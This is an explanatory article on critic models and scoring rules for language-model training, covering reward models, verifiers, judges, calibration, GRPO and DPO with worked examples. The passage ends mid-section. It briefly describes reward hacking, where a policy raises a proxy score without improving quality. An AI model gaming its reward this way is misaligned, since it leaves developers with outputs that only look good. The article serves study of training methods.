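# Critic models as feedback for language model text generation, and how their scoring rules are designed

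## What a critic is and what a scoring rule does

In work on language models, a critic is a trained model that judges text written by another language model, called the generator. Developers use the critic's judgements to choose among several drafts, to tell the generator what to fix, or to train the generator to write drafts that the critic judges more favourably. A scoring rule, in the most common sense, turns the critic's judgement into a number. Developers use that number for selection and training, so the design of the rule determines much of what the generator writes.

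Some tasks need no critic because a program can check the output. It can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with an answer key, or run code against tests with known results. Agnihotri and Kapoor point out in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) that neither method works on a proof in ordinary prose, a partly correct solution or an open-ended answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of two chatbot poems about an optimistic goldfish. Readers can disagree about which is better, and there is no answer key. The same is true of most writing, advice and argument.

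Even where a checker exists, it can miss a lot. A check on the final answer gives full marks to a solution that reaches the right number by a bad argument. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that combined exact checks on closed questions with critics' scores on open ones and got better results than either method gave alone.

People did the judging in the early work, but they are slow. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), experienced programmers who were paid to review model-written code took a median of about fifty minutes per review. Even a fairly small training run by Agnihotri and Kapoor needed scores for 25,600 answers.

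### One question, from prompt to feedback

A medical question from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) will serve as an example. A 50-year-old man weighs 65 kg and has severe metabolic acidosis, meaning his blood is far too acidic. His blood's base deficit, a measure of how much acid-neutralising base it lacks, is 40 milliequivalents (mEq) per litre. How much sodium bicarbonate should he receive in the first four hours? In the reference answer, the full requirement is 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq, but the recommended initial dose is only about 150 mEq because rapid overcorrection can harm the patient.

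Suppose a generator writes two drafts. Draft A does the multiplication correctly and recommends all 780 mEq. Draft B does the same multiplication, recommends 150 mEq and explains why. A program that searched for "150" would pass draft B, but it would also pass a draft that recommended 150 mEq every hour, so judging a draft requires reading the whole answer.

The critic takes the question and a draft and returns a judgement, which can take several forms. A reward model returns a single number, perhaps 0.3 for draft A and 0.9 for draft B. A verifier answers a yes/no question, such as whether the recommended dose is safe. A judge, which is a general language model instructed to grade, might give the drafts 4 and 9 out of 10. A critic can also write a critique: "The draft gives the whole calculated deficit as the first dose and does not mention the danger of rapid correction." Gunjal and colleagues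 also give their judge a rubric, a weighted list of criteria specific to the question.

The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-N, which draws N drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. In this example, N is two and the user sees draft B. The generator doesn't change. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which do extra computation on each query, often use related techniques.

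A generator can use a written critique to revise its draft. It receives draft A with the comment about the dose and writes a new draft. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports a real example. A model had summarised a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, the critique objected that the setting was a video game, and the revised summary placed the kingdom in Minecraft.

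The third use, reinforcement learning, changes the generator, which is called the policy during this training. The policy writes answers to a large set of prompts, the critic scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The cycle then repeats with new answers. The policy doesn't need to be shown correct answers, because it learns about quality through the score.

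That makes the score a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality people want, and a policy can learn to raise the one without the other (reward hacking). The usual first precaution is to charge the policy for drifting away from the model it started as. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, write the full reward as

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

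where *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer and *r* the critic's score. The fraction compares the probability of that answer under the policy with its probability under the starting model, and β sets the price. With β at 0.1, an answer that the policy now writes twenty times as often as the starting model did loses 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3 points. That would wipe out half the gap between drafts A and B. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and hence the name KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for it. It deters the policy from collapsing onto a single way of writing, and it keeps the policy's text close to the kind the reward model saw in its own training.

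An algorithm also has to compare each score with what is typical for the prompt, since 0.6 may be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one. The older standard method, PPO, trains a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which takes less compute because it doesn't train this second model. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 become +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Adding 0.1 to all four scores would not change these values, because the average would also rise by 0.1. Training then makes the first two answers more probable and the last two less probable.

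### From human comparisons to rubrics

Critics of this kind grew out of attempts to replace hand-written reward functions with human judgement. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) described a system in which people compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, a neural network learned a reward function from their choices, and the agent trained on that function. Stiennon and colleagues applied the idea to text in 2020. They collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained a reward model to predict which summary a person would prefer. They then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy on the reward model's scores. People preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries in 61% of comparisons, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. OpenAI later used the same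 general method to train ChatGPT.

A reward model outputs a score without explaining it. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques of summaries, and people who read those critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT to critique code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, though the models also described bugs that did not exist. Researchers developed written criteria over the same period. Constitutional AI (2022) applied one fixed set of principles to every prompt. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) trace the development from those principles to the question-by-question rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues turned into rewards in 2025. Large developers now use rubrics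 in training. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, DeepSeek-V4's training replaced single-number reward models with a critic that writes its judgement under a rubric, and the policy itself serves as the critic. Kimi K3 uses a judge that writes a rubric and then ranks candidate answers in a tournament of paired comparisons.

### Three rules with one name

"Scoring rule" can mean three different things in this setting.

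An output-scoring rule turns the critic's judgement of a text into a number. Draft A has correct arithmetic but a dangerous dose. A pass/fail rule gives it 0, with no credit for the correct formula, while a ten-point grade might give it 4. The checklist rule in Gunjal and colleagues adds up the weights of the criteria the draft meets and divides by the total weight, so the correct formula raises the score and the missing warning lowers it. The generator would get different feedback from each rule, even if the critic noticed the same faults each time.

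A critique-scoring rule decides how good a piece of written feedback is, and therefore what reward a critic gets for writing it. Feedback can be hard to score because its quality depends on its purpose. McAleese and colleagues give the example of two reviews of the same faulty program, one that correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, and one that raises two minor quibbles and contains no errors. Their raters scored each review from 1 to 7 separately on whether it covered every severe problem, whether it caught one particular known bug, whether it invented bugs or nitpicked, and how helpful it was overall. A reward model then learned to predict the overall ranking, and CriticGPT trained on that model's scores, so the reward model acted as a critic of the reviews CriticGPT generated.

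The oldest of the three senses comes from forecasting. A proper scoring rule grades stated probabilities once the outcome is known, by a formula under which honesty gives the best expected result. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance that an answer is safe:

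- Reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.
- Reporting 1.0 gives 0.30, and reporting 0.5 gives 0.25.

No other report does better than 0.7. If the penalty were the plain difference instead of its square, an honest 0.7 would receive an average penalty of 0.42 and a false claim of certainty only 0.30, so the rule would reward forecasters for exaggerating. The logarithmic score, whose penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, is also proper.

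A proper scoring rule needs an outcome to compare the prediction with. For the bicarbonate question, somebody has to decide whether the answer was safe, and for a poem it is not obvious what would count as the outcome.

### Ranking and calibration

A critic can be good in two separate ways, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well it ranks good texts above bad ones. The common measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen good text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one. *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease* explains AUC in the same way for sick and healthy patients. An AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Calibration is how closely the critic's stated probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, about 80% of the texts that a calibrated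 critic scores at 0.8 are good.

Take four answers to the bicarbonate question, two of them safe, and three invented critics that state the probability that each answer is safe.

| | Safe? | Inflated critic | Spread-out critic | Constant critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | yes | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Answer 2 | yes | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Answer 3 | no | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Answer 4 | no | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
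| AUC | | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Average score (half are safe) | | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The inflated critic ranks the answers perfectly, but it gives two unsafe answers at least a 92% chance of being safe. Its Brier score is worse than that of the constant critic, which does not distinguish between answers. The constant critic's average is exactly right, but it is useless for choosing between answers. A critic that always states the base rate gets a perfect score on a pure calibration measure, so Agnihotri and Kapoor do not use such a measure to choose between critics. They rely on proper scoring rules, which respond to both calibration and the ability to distinguish between answers.

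Whether the inflation does any harm depends on how the developer uses the scores. Best-of-N picks answer 1 under both the inflated critic and the spread-out one. GRPO also treats the two critics' scores identically, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns both sets into +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The version of GRPO in Agnihotri and Kapoor leaves out the division, so the inflated critic's training signal is ten times weaker. If the developer instead releases every answer that scores above a fixed cut-off of 0.5, both unsafe doses are released under the inflated critic.

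*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models that predict a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using a validation study of two million British patients. The models ranked patients almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776, but the model with the higher AUC overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the well-calibrated model would select 110. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* reports a similar pattern among five models for deep vein thrombosis. Their AUCs were between 0.81 and 0.84, but one model overestimated and another underestimated the risk in parts of the range.

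A critic can improve one quality without worsening the other. Stretching the inflated critic's scores apart would turn them into the spread-out critic's scores without changing the ranking. But finding out that they need stretching takes labelled examples. Four texts can show only that an average is off. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the outcome and 200 without for a precise curve of stated against actual frequency. Developers of large models seldom publish calibration results. Agnihotri and Kapoor found no report of calibration for the critics behind DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 or Kimi K3, though their firm builds a calibrated critic and so has an interest in the gap.

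## How a critic turns a text into a score

A language model reads a text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After the last token, it has computed a long list of numbers that summarises the text. In ordinary use, a final layer converts that list into a probability for every token that could come next. To get a critic's score from the same list, developers can attach a new final layer that outputs one number, look up the probability of a token such as "yes", or let the model write out a grade. These methods are called readouts, and they differ in how finely they separate two answers and in whether scores on different prompts can be compared.

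### One number, learned from comparisons

To build a scalar reward model, developers replace a language model's next-token prediction layer with a single-output layer whose weights start out random. The resulting model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one but no target scores.

The link between scores and labels is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, give the usual version, in which only the gap between the two scores matters:

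$$P(\text{good beats bad}) = \sigma(r_{\text{good}} - r_{\text{bad}}), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, −log σ(r_good − r_bad), averaged over all the pairs.

| Gap between the scores | Predicted chance that the better answer wins | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (wrong order) | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |

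Raising the gap from −1 to 0 lowers the loss by 0.62, while raising it from 1 to 2 lowers it by only 0.19. Pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order therefore have the most influence on training. The table also shows how to interpret the scores. If a reward model of this kind gave the two bicarbonate drafts 0.3 and 0.9, the gap of 0.6 would mean a 65% chance that a labeller prefers draft B.

A reward model's prediction and loss for a training pair depend only on the gap between the two scores. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so the model could add 100 to every score for one prompt and subtract 5 from every score for another without changing the loss. A score of 4 on a greeting and 2.5 on a legal question therefore do not show that the generator answered the greeting better. Best-of-N and GRPO are unaffected, but a single cut-off for all prompts would not work, and the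 scores do not show which prompts the generator handles worst.

The loss also ignores how much better the winner was. Li and colleagues had a large model rate each answer against five safety rules, chosen for each pair from a pool of 100, and averaged the ratings. They then recorded only which answer had the higher average. Training on a thousand such pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter reward model from 92.7% to 95.1% on the safety part of RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a critic scores the better of two answers higher. The model had already been trained as a reward model, which makes it less surprising that so few pairs were enough.

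### The probability of "yes"

A verifier learns from individual answers labeled correct or incorrect. It outputs a probability *p* that the answer is correct, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is the logarithmic score from forecasting, which is −log *p* for a correct answer and −log(1 − *p*) for an incorrect one. At *p* = 0.8, the loss is 0.22 if the answer is correct and 1.61 if it is not. Unlike comparisons, these labels fix the level of the scores, because 0.8 is supposed to mean the same thing on every prompt. Agnihotri and Kapoor's calibrated decision rewards are meant to make this true in practice.

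A general language model can serve as a verifier without a new layer. The developer asks it whether the answer is correct and reads the probabilities it assigns to the next token. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all tokens that count as "yes" and divides that sum by the total probability of the "yes" and "no" tokens. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.60, "yes" 0.12 and "No" 0.18, and the remaining 0.10 is spread over irrelevant words. The score is 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80.

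Having the model write its verdict would lose most of the information in its probabilities. Answers scored 0.95 and 0.60 would normally both get a "yes", so the developer could no longer rank them. However, the probabilities are not always fully available. *Auditing the Judge* checks the effect of using a commercial service that reveals only the 20 most probable tokens.

A verifier can be very small if its task is narrow. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder, a type of model that reads and classifies text but does not write it, with 210 million parameters. It was trained on about a million examples that a larger language model had labelled as correct or incorrect. The encoder takes a question, a candidate answer and a reference answer, and outputs the probability that the candidate is correct. A probability above 0.5 counts as "correct".

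The encoder's labels matched the larger model's on 97.7% of multiple-choice answers, 93.9% of mathematics answers and 89.2% of answers drawn from a given passage. A program that searched for the final answer by pattern matching scored 88.8%, 87.3% and 73.0%. General judges with 12 to 14 billion parameters did about as well as the encoder. The comparison somewhat favours the encoder because the larger model labelled both the training and the test data, though human annotators agreed with its labels 97.5% of the time.

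The encoder relies heavily on the reference answer. When the researchers trained it without the question, its accuracy on mathematics stayed at 93.9%. It was checking whether two answers matched, which is much easier than solving the problem but requires a reference answer.

### Why judges repeat the same few grades

A judge asked for a grade tends to reuse the same few grades. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had models released in 2024 grade answers from 1 to 9, one answer at a time. On RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B gave both answers the same grade in 35% of pairs, and GPT-4o in 17%. With a finer scale of 1 to 99, GPT-4o's share of ties rose to 20%.

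A judge model can give two answers the same grade even when its probabilities for them differ. It computes a probability for every digit, but the usual setting prints only the most probable one. Suppose a judge's probabilities for answer C are 10% on 6, 35% on 7, 50% on 8 and 5% on 9. For answer D they are 5% on 7, 50% on 8 and 45% on 9. The judge writes "8" both times, although most of the remaining probability is below 8 for C and above 8 for D.

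The remedy is to average the digits, weighting each one by its probability:

$$s = \sum_{k=0}^{9} k \, p(k)$$

Answer C now scores 7.50 and answer D 8.40. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024) credits the method to G-Eval, a 2023 system, and rescales the probabilities of the allowed grades so they add up to 1. Without that step, answer D's score would fall to 7.56 if the judge put 10% of its probability on words instead of digits, even though the answer was the same.

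Across four judges, two benchmarks and several prompt formats, Wang, Zhang and Choi found that a judge's average grade was more accurate than its most probable grade in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judges graded single answers on RewardBench without writing any reasoning, using the average raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%. Nearly all of the gain came from breaking ties, which earned half a point each. Llama had tied 35% of the pairs, and the average picked the better answer in 69% of those, which accounts for 6.7 of the 7.1 points it gained. For GPT-4o, breaking ties accounts for 3.7 of the 4.0 points.

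*Judging It, Washing It* (2025) also found that weighted-average scores separated companies on a climate "A-List" from other companies better than the printed grades did. *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026) and *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) both use the weighted average as their standard score.

Single digits are convenient because each is normally one token. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) explains that a model writes a grade such as 3.8 as "3", then a point, then "8", so the probability of the first token covers everything from 3.0 to 3.9 and gives little information about 3.8 in particular. Restricting the model to whole numbers avoids this problem but rounds 3.8 up to 4, although an average of the whole numbers, weighted by their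 token probabilities, can still be 3.8. Developers can also train the digit probabilities on human ratings, such as the marks between 0 and 1 that *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) assigns to critiques. The training target can be, for example, a bell curve centred on the rating.

The method separates texts less well when the judge puts nearly all its probability on one grade. *Unused information in token probability distribution of generative LLM* (2024) reports that this often happened with summaries, and recovers the differences by raising the temperature to 10, which flattens the probabilities. A split of 99.9% to 0.1% becomes roughly 67% to 33%. This can help with ranking, but the flattened numbers no longer show how likely the judge was to give each grade.

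Even without flattening, the average is a position on the judge's own scale and doesn't correspond to a fixed probability. A judge can score a text 5 by putting all its probability on 5 or by splitting it evenly between 1 and 9.

### Writing a critique before the score

A critic can also work through an answer in writing before scoring it. On the bicarbonate question, it could calculate the deficit, point out that draft A gives the whole amount at once, and then assign a score. Researchers call this kind of critic a generative reward model.

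*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes Critic-RM, a model that writes a critique of an answer and then produces a scalar score from the answer and the critique together. Training it does not require critiques from a stronger model. A language model writes several critiques of each answer, each with a grade from 1 to 10, and the researchers keep only the pairs of answers in which the one people preferred also has the higher average grade. The model then either merges an answer's critiques into a summary or grades the critiques and keeps the best.

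Training a model to write critiques and assign scores at the same time is difficult because critique writing improves over several passes through the data, while the scalar score starts to overfit after one. Yu and colleagues therefore train only critique writing at first, then shift the weight towards the Bradley–Terry loss, which trains the score, in the last pass. They report accuracy 3.7% to 7.3% higher than that of standard reward models and prompted judges.

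DeepSeek-GRM writes its grades as text and has no scalar output. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) train it to write principles for judging the question, then critiques, then a grade from 1 to 10 for each answer. When there are several answers, the critic earns a reward of 1 if it gives the best one the highest grade, and −1 otherwise. The researchers also trained critics that produce scores in other ways, using the same base model, Gemma-2-27B, and as much of the same data as each could use. The table shows their accuracy on two of the benchmarks and overall.

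| Critic | Readout | PPE Correctness | RMB | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-BTRM | scalar | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| CLoud | critique, then scalar | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | critique, then written grade | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 samples | sum of the grades | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 samples, filtered | sum of the grades from the best half | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

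The scalar critic and a single written judgement from the generative critic differed by only 1.3 points overall, but by much more on individual benchmarks. The scalar critic was much better on PPE Correctness, which uses questions with checkable answers, and much worse on RMB, which measures helpfulness and harmlessness. A developer scoring mathematics would have had little reason to choose the generative critic.

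The main advantage of a generative reward model is that it can write a different critique each time it judges the same answer, whereas a scalar reward model returns the same number every time. Liu and colleagues add up the grades, so eight attempts on a ten-point scale can give any total from 8 to 80. Eight samples raised overall accuracy to 70.6, from 67.9 with one random sample. However, a single judgement written with the most probable token at each step reached 69.9, only 0.7 points below the eight-sample result. CLoud, whose critiques vary but whose scalar score hardly does, gained just 0.3 points from eight samples. The larger improvement came from filtering with a second reward model, which scores the critiques and discards the worse half.

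Writing a critique before grading can also make the grade less informative. If the critique calls a dose dangerous, for example, a low grade is almost certain, and the digit probabilities no longer reflect the chance that the judge might have written a different critique. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that, with grades rescaled from 0 to 1, the typical spread of GPT-4o's digit probabilities on RewardBench fell from 0.103 to 0.039 when it reasoned first. Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.3% with averaged digits and no reasoning, and 72.7% with reasoning. Sampling several critiques recovers some of the lost variation but takes much more computation.

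Training a judge to reason appears to work better than telling a general model to explain itself. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train judges to reason before choosing between two answers. They made their own 22,000 training pairs. For everyday requests, the worse answer was a reply to a distorted version of the request, and for mathematics it was a solution that reached the wrong result. Training raised the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on PPE Correctness from 65.7% to 72.9%.

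That comparison doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of training. The scalar DeepSeek-BTRM, which has 27 billion parameters but was trained on more than ten times as many pairs, scored 66.7% on the same test. On the human-preference part of PPE, it beat the larger J1 by 68.3% to 66.3%.

### One answer at a time, or two

A judge that sees two answers side by side can compare them directly, which helps strong models. In tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi, GPT-4o reached 90.5% on RewardBench when it chose between two answers and 88.0% when it graded each alone. Smaller models often did better with one answer at a time.

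When a critic compares two answers, its verdict can depend on their order. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, Whitehouse and colleagues found that the untrained Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly 67.4% of the time with the answers in one order and 42.3% with the order reversed. Training on both orders did not eliminate the effect. On PPE Correctness, the 8-billion-parameter J1 had similar accuracy in each order (59.2% and 58.4%), but it was right in both orders for only 39.1% of pairs and changed its verdict in 36.8%. Rewarding it only when both verdicts were correct reduced the share of changed verdicts to 28.7%.

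The researchers also trained a version of J1 that sees one answer at a time, so the order in which answers are presented can't affect its scores. It reads an answer, reasons, and writes a score from 0 to 10. The training data had labels for pairs but no grades for single answers, so training rewards the judge when the better answer of a pair gets the higher score. As with the Bradley–Terry loss, the reward depends only on which score is higher, and the labels don't determine whether a good answer should get a 6 or a 9.

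The 8-billion-parameter version of the single-answer judge was right on 53.8% of pairs and tied on 9.4%. Whitehouse and colleagues compare this with 39.1% for the pairwise judge and conclude that judging single answers is better. But their measure is stricter for the pairwise judge, which has to be right in both orders. If a tie counts as half a point, the single-answer judge scores 58.5%, and the pairwise judge averages 58.8% over the two orders. At 70 billion parameters, the figures are 71.9% and 72.6%. The two formats are therefore about equally accurate on this benchmark, but the single-answer judge has the practical advantage that its verdicts don't depend on the order of the answers.

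Pairwise verdicts can also fail to form a ranking, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *TrustJudge* that 15.2% of the groups of answers compared by Llama-3.1-70B contained cycles or inconsistent ties. They reduced this to 4.4% by judging each pair in both orders and adding each answer's probabilities of winning. Suppose the judge prefers A with 70% probability when A comes first, but only 45% when A comes second. The written verdicts contradict each other, and the common practice is to record a tie. Adding the probabilities gives 1.15 for A and 0.85 for B, so A wins.

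A judge's scores can conflict with its direct comparisons. Llama's grades on a five-point scale conflicted with its direct comparison in 23.3% of pairs, often because both texts got the same grade. Using a finer scale and averaging over the probabilities of its grades lowered that to 14.9%.

### The cost of a judgement

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues estimate that a model needs two operations per parameter for every token it writes. Reading a token takes about the same amount of computation. Whitehouse and colleagues report that J1 writes 300 to 400 tokens to judge one answer and about 500 to judge a pair. The table applies these figures to an 8-billion-parameter critic, a 200-token question and 800-token answers, and gives computation as a multiple of what the scalar readout needs.

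| Readout | Tokens written | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder with 210 million parameters | 0 | 0.03 |
| Scalar reward model | 0 | 1 |
| Probability of "yes", or average over digits | 1 | 1 |
| One written judgement of one answer | 350 | 1.35 |
| One pair, judged in both orders | 1,000 | 4.6 (for two answers) |
| 32 written judgements of one answer | 11,200 | 12.2 |

Waiting times differ by more than these ratios because a model reads many tokens at once but writes them one after another. The encoder takes about 200 milliseconds per answer on a laptop processor. For the 25,600 answers in Agnihotri and Kapoor's training run, a judge like J1 would write about 9 million tokens with one judgement per answer and about 287 million with 32. In J1's tests, using 32 judgements raised the 70-billion-parameter judge's overall accuracy on PPE from 69.6% to 70.4%.

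## How the score changes what the generator writes

A critic's score affects the generator's text only through how developers use it. They can discard answers that score below a cut-off, pick the best of several answers, build pairs of better and worse answers for later training, use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, or steer the generator word by word. Each use depends on a different property of the scores, so a critic can work for one use and fail for another.

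### Filtering by a threshold

The simplest filter keeps every answer that scores above a fixed cut-off, which is the same for all prompts. A product can withhold the rest from users, and a training pipeline can use the answers that pass as examples for the generator to imitate. A score of 0.7 therefore has to mean the same thing for a medical question as for a poem request. This rules out scalar reward models trained only on comparisons, because their scores are not comparable across prompts.

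Even accurate scores can produce lopsided training data when developers keep only the answers that score above a cutoff. The generator already does well on easy prompts, so most of the kept answers come from those prompts, and hard prompts may contribute none. Developers can avoid this by keeping the best answer to each prompt, whatever its score, as in best-of-N.

### Choosing among several answers

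Best-of-N needs only the right order among answers to the same prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a critic that ranks every pair of answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, however close together its scores are. But real critics make mistakes, and the usual check can hide the ones that affect which answer is picked.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four candidate answers: two from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. The judge scored each answer on its own, from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with the dataset's reference scores.

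Over the whole dataset, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.47, which developers often consider good enough. But choosing the judge's top-scoring answer achieved only 21% of the gain that a perfect choice would have brought over a random one. For example, if random choices averaged 0.70 in quality and perfect choices 0.90, this judge's choices would average 0.742. The judge picked the best of the four answers for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for random picks.

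A judge can reach a high correlation over a whole dataset just by telling easy prompts from hard ones. Here is an invented example with two prompts, with two answers each.

| | Reference score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, answer 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Easy prompt, answer 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Hard prompt, answer 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Hard prompt, answer 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The correlation over all four answers is 0.96, yet the judge gives the worse answer the higher score on both prompts. The judge would work well as a filter with a cut-off of 0.5, but using it for best-of-N would be worse than choosing at random. In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% in the judge's. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average, the correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.27.

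Tied scores made it harder for the judge to pick the better answer. It used only about 20 different scores on its 100-point scale and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs, compared with 16% for the reference scores. Even in pairs where neither the judge nor the reference scores had a tie, they favoured the same answer only 67.6% of the time. In a smaller test, averaging five scores per answer removed most of the ties for first place but raised the share of correct choices by only three percentage points.

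Asking the judge to compare answers directly helped in one test and hurt in another. On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison raised the share of the possible gain captured from 21% to 61%. In the other test, GPT-4.1-mini captured 26% of the gain when it scored four answers separately but 12% when it compared every pair, which also used more than twice as many tokens. Recalibrating the scores without changing their order raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average across five judges, but left the quality of the choices almost unchanged because it cannot move a lower-ranked answer to the top.

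All five judges had a lower correlation within prompts than overall, and they captured between 19% (Llama-3.3-70B) and 69% (GPT-5.2) of the possible gain. Landesberg estimates that a judge needs a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4 to capture half the possible gain. The test answers also have to resemble the ones the judge will score. Adding one deliberately unhelpful answer per prompt raised GPT-5's overall correlation to 0.82, but GPT-5 was no better at separating the similar answers. The closest match to ordinary best-of-N was a pilot in which one model wrote all four answers. The judge captured 2% of the possible gain despite an overall correlation of 0.70, though the pilot had only 24 prompts. Landesberg also cautions that the reference scores in the main test are only a stand-in for quality.

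### Making preference pairs

A developer can also use the scores to build a training set. The generator writes several answers to each prompt, and the developer stores the highest-scoring one as "chosen" and the lowest-scoring one as "rejected". Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method, then trains the generator on these pairs with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}})}-\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}})}\right]\right)$$

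Direct preference optimization trains the generator with the Bradley–Terry loss, using the generator's log-probabilities in place of a reward model's scores. The loss falls as the ratio of the generator's probability to the starting model's rises for the chosen answer compared with the rejected one. The critic is used only before this training starts, to determine which answer is chosen and which is rejected.

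When scores are used to build preference pairs, only their order within each prompt counts, as with best-of-N. Scores of 0.51 and 0.50 produce the same pair as scores of 0.9 and 0.1, so training doesn't reflect how much better the chosen answer scored. Developers can reduce wrong labels by dropping pairs with small score gaps. Errors do more harm than in best-of-N, where a wrong choice affects one answer, because a reversed pair trains the generator to prefer the worse answer. If a developer built pairs at random from the scores of Landesberg's main judge, two thirds would be ties and about a third of the rest would be reversed. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring of many answers should give fewer ties and reversals, because the score gaps are usually wider.

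### One step of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Suppose the policy writes four answers to the bicarbonate question, and the critic gives them 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. GRPO subtracts the group's average of 0.2 from each score to get the answers' advantages, which are −0.1, −0.1, 0 and +0.2. Training pushes the log-probability of each answer up or down in proportion to its advantage, so the fourth answer becomes more probable, the first two less probable, and the third gets no push.

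A toy policy can write only these four answers, each with a probability of 25%. One step adds each answer's advantage to the logarithm of its probability, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. They become 22.4%, 22.4%, 24.8% and 30.3%, and the expected score rises from 0.200 to 0.216. The fourth answer gains the most because it scored higher than the other three, but it may still be a bad answer. If all four scores were the same, as they are when every answer fails a pass/fail check, the advantages would be zero and the step would leave the probabilities unchanged.

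Standard GRPO then divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.122 here. The table compares this group with one whose scores are a hundred times closer together.

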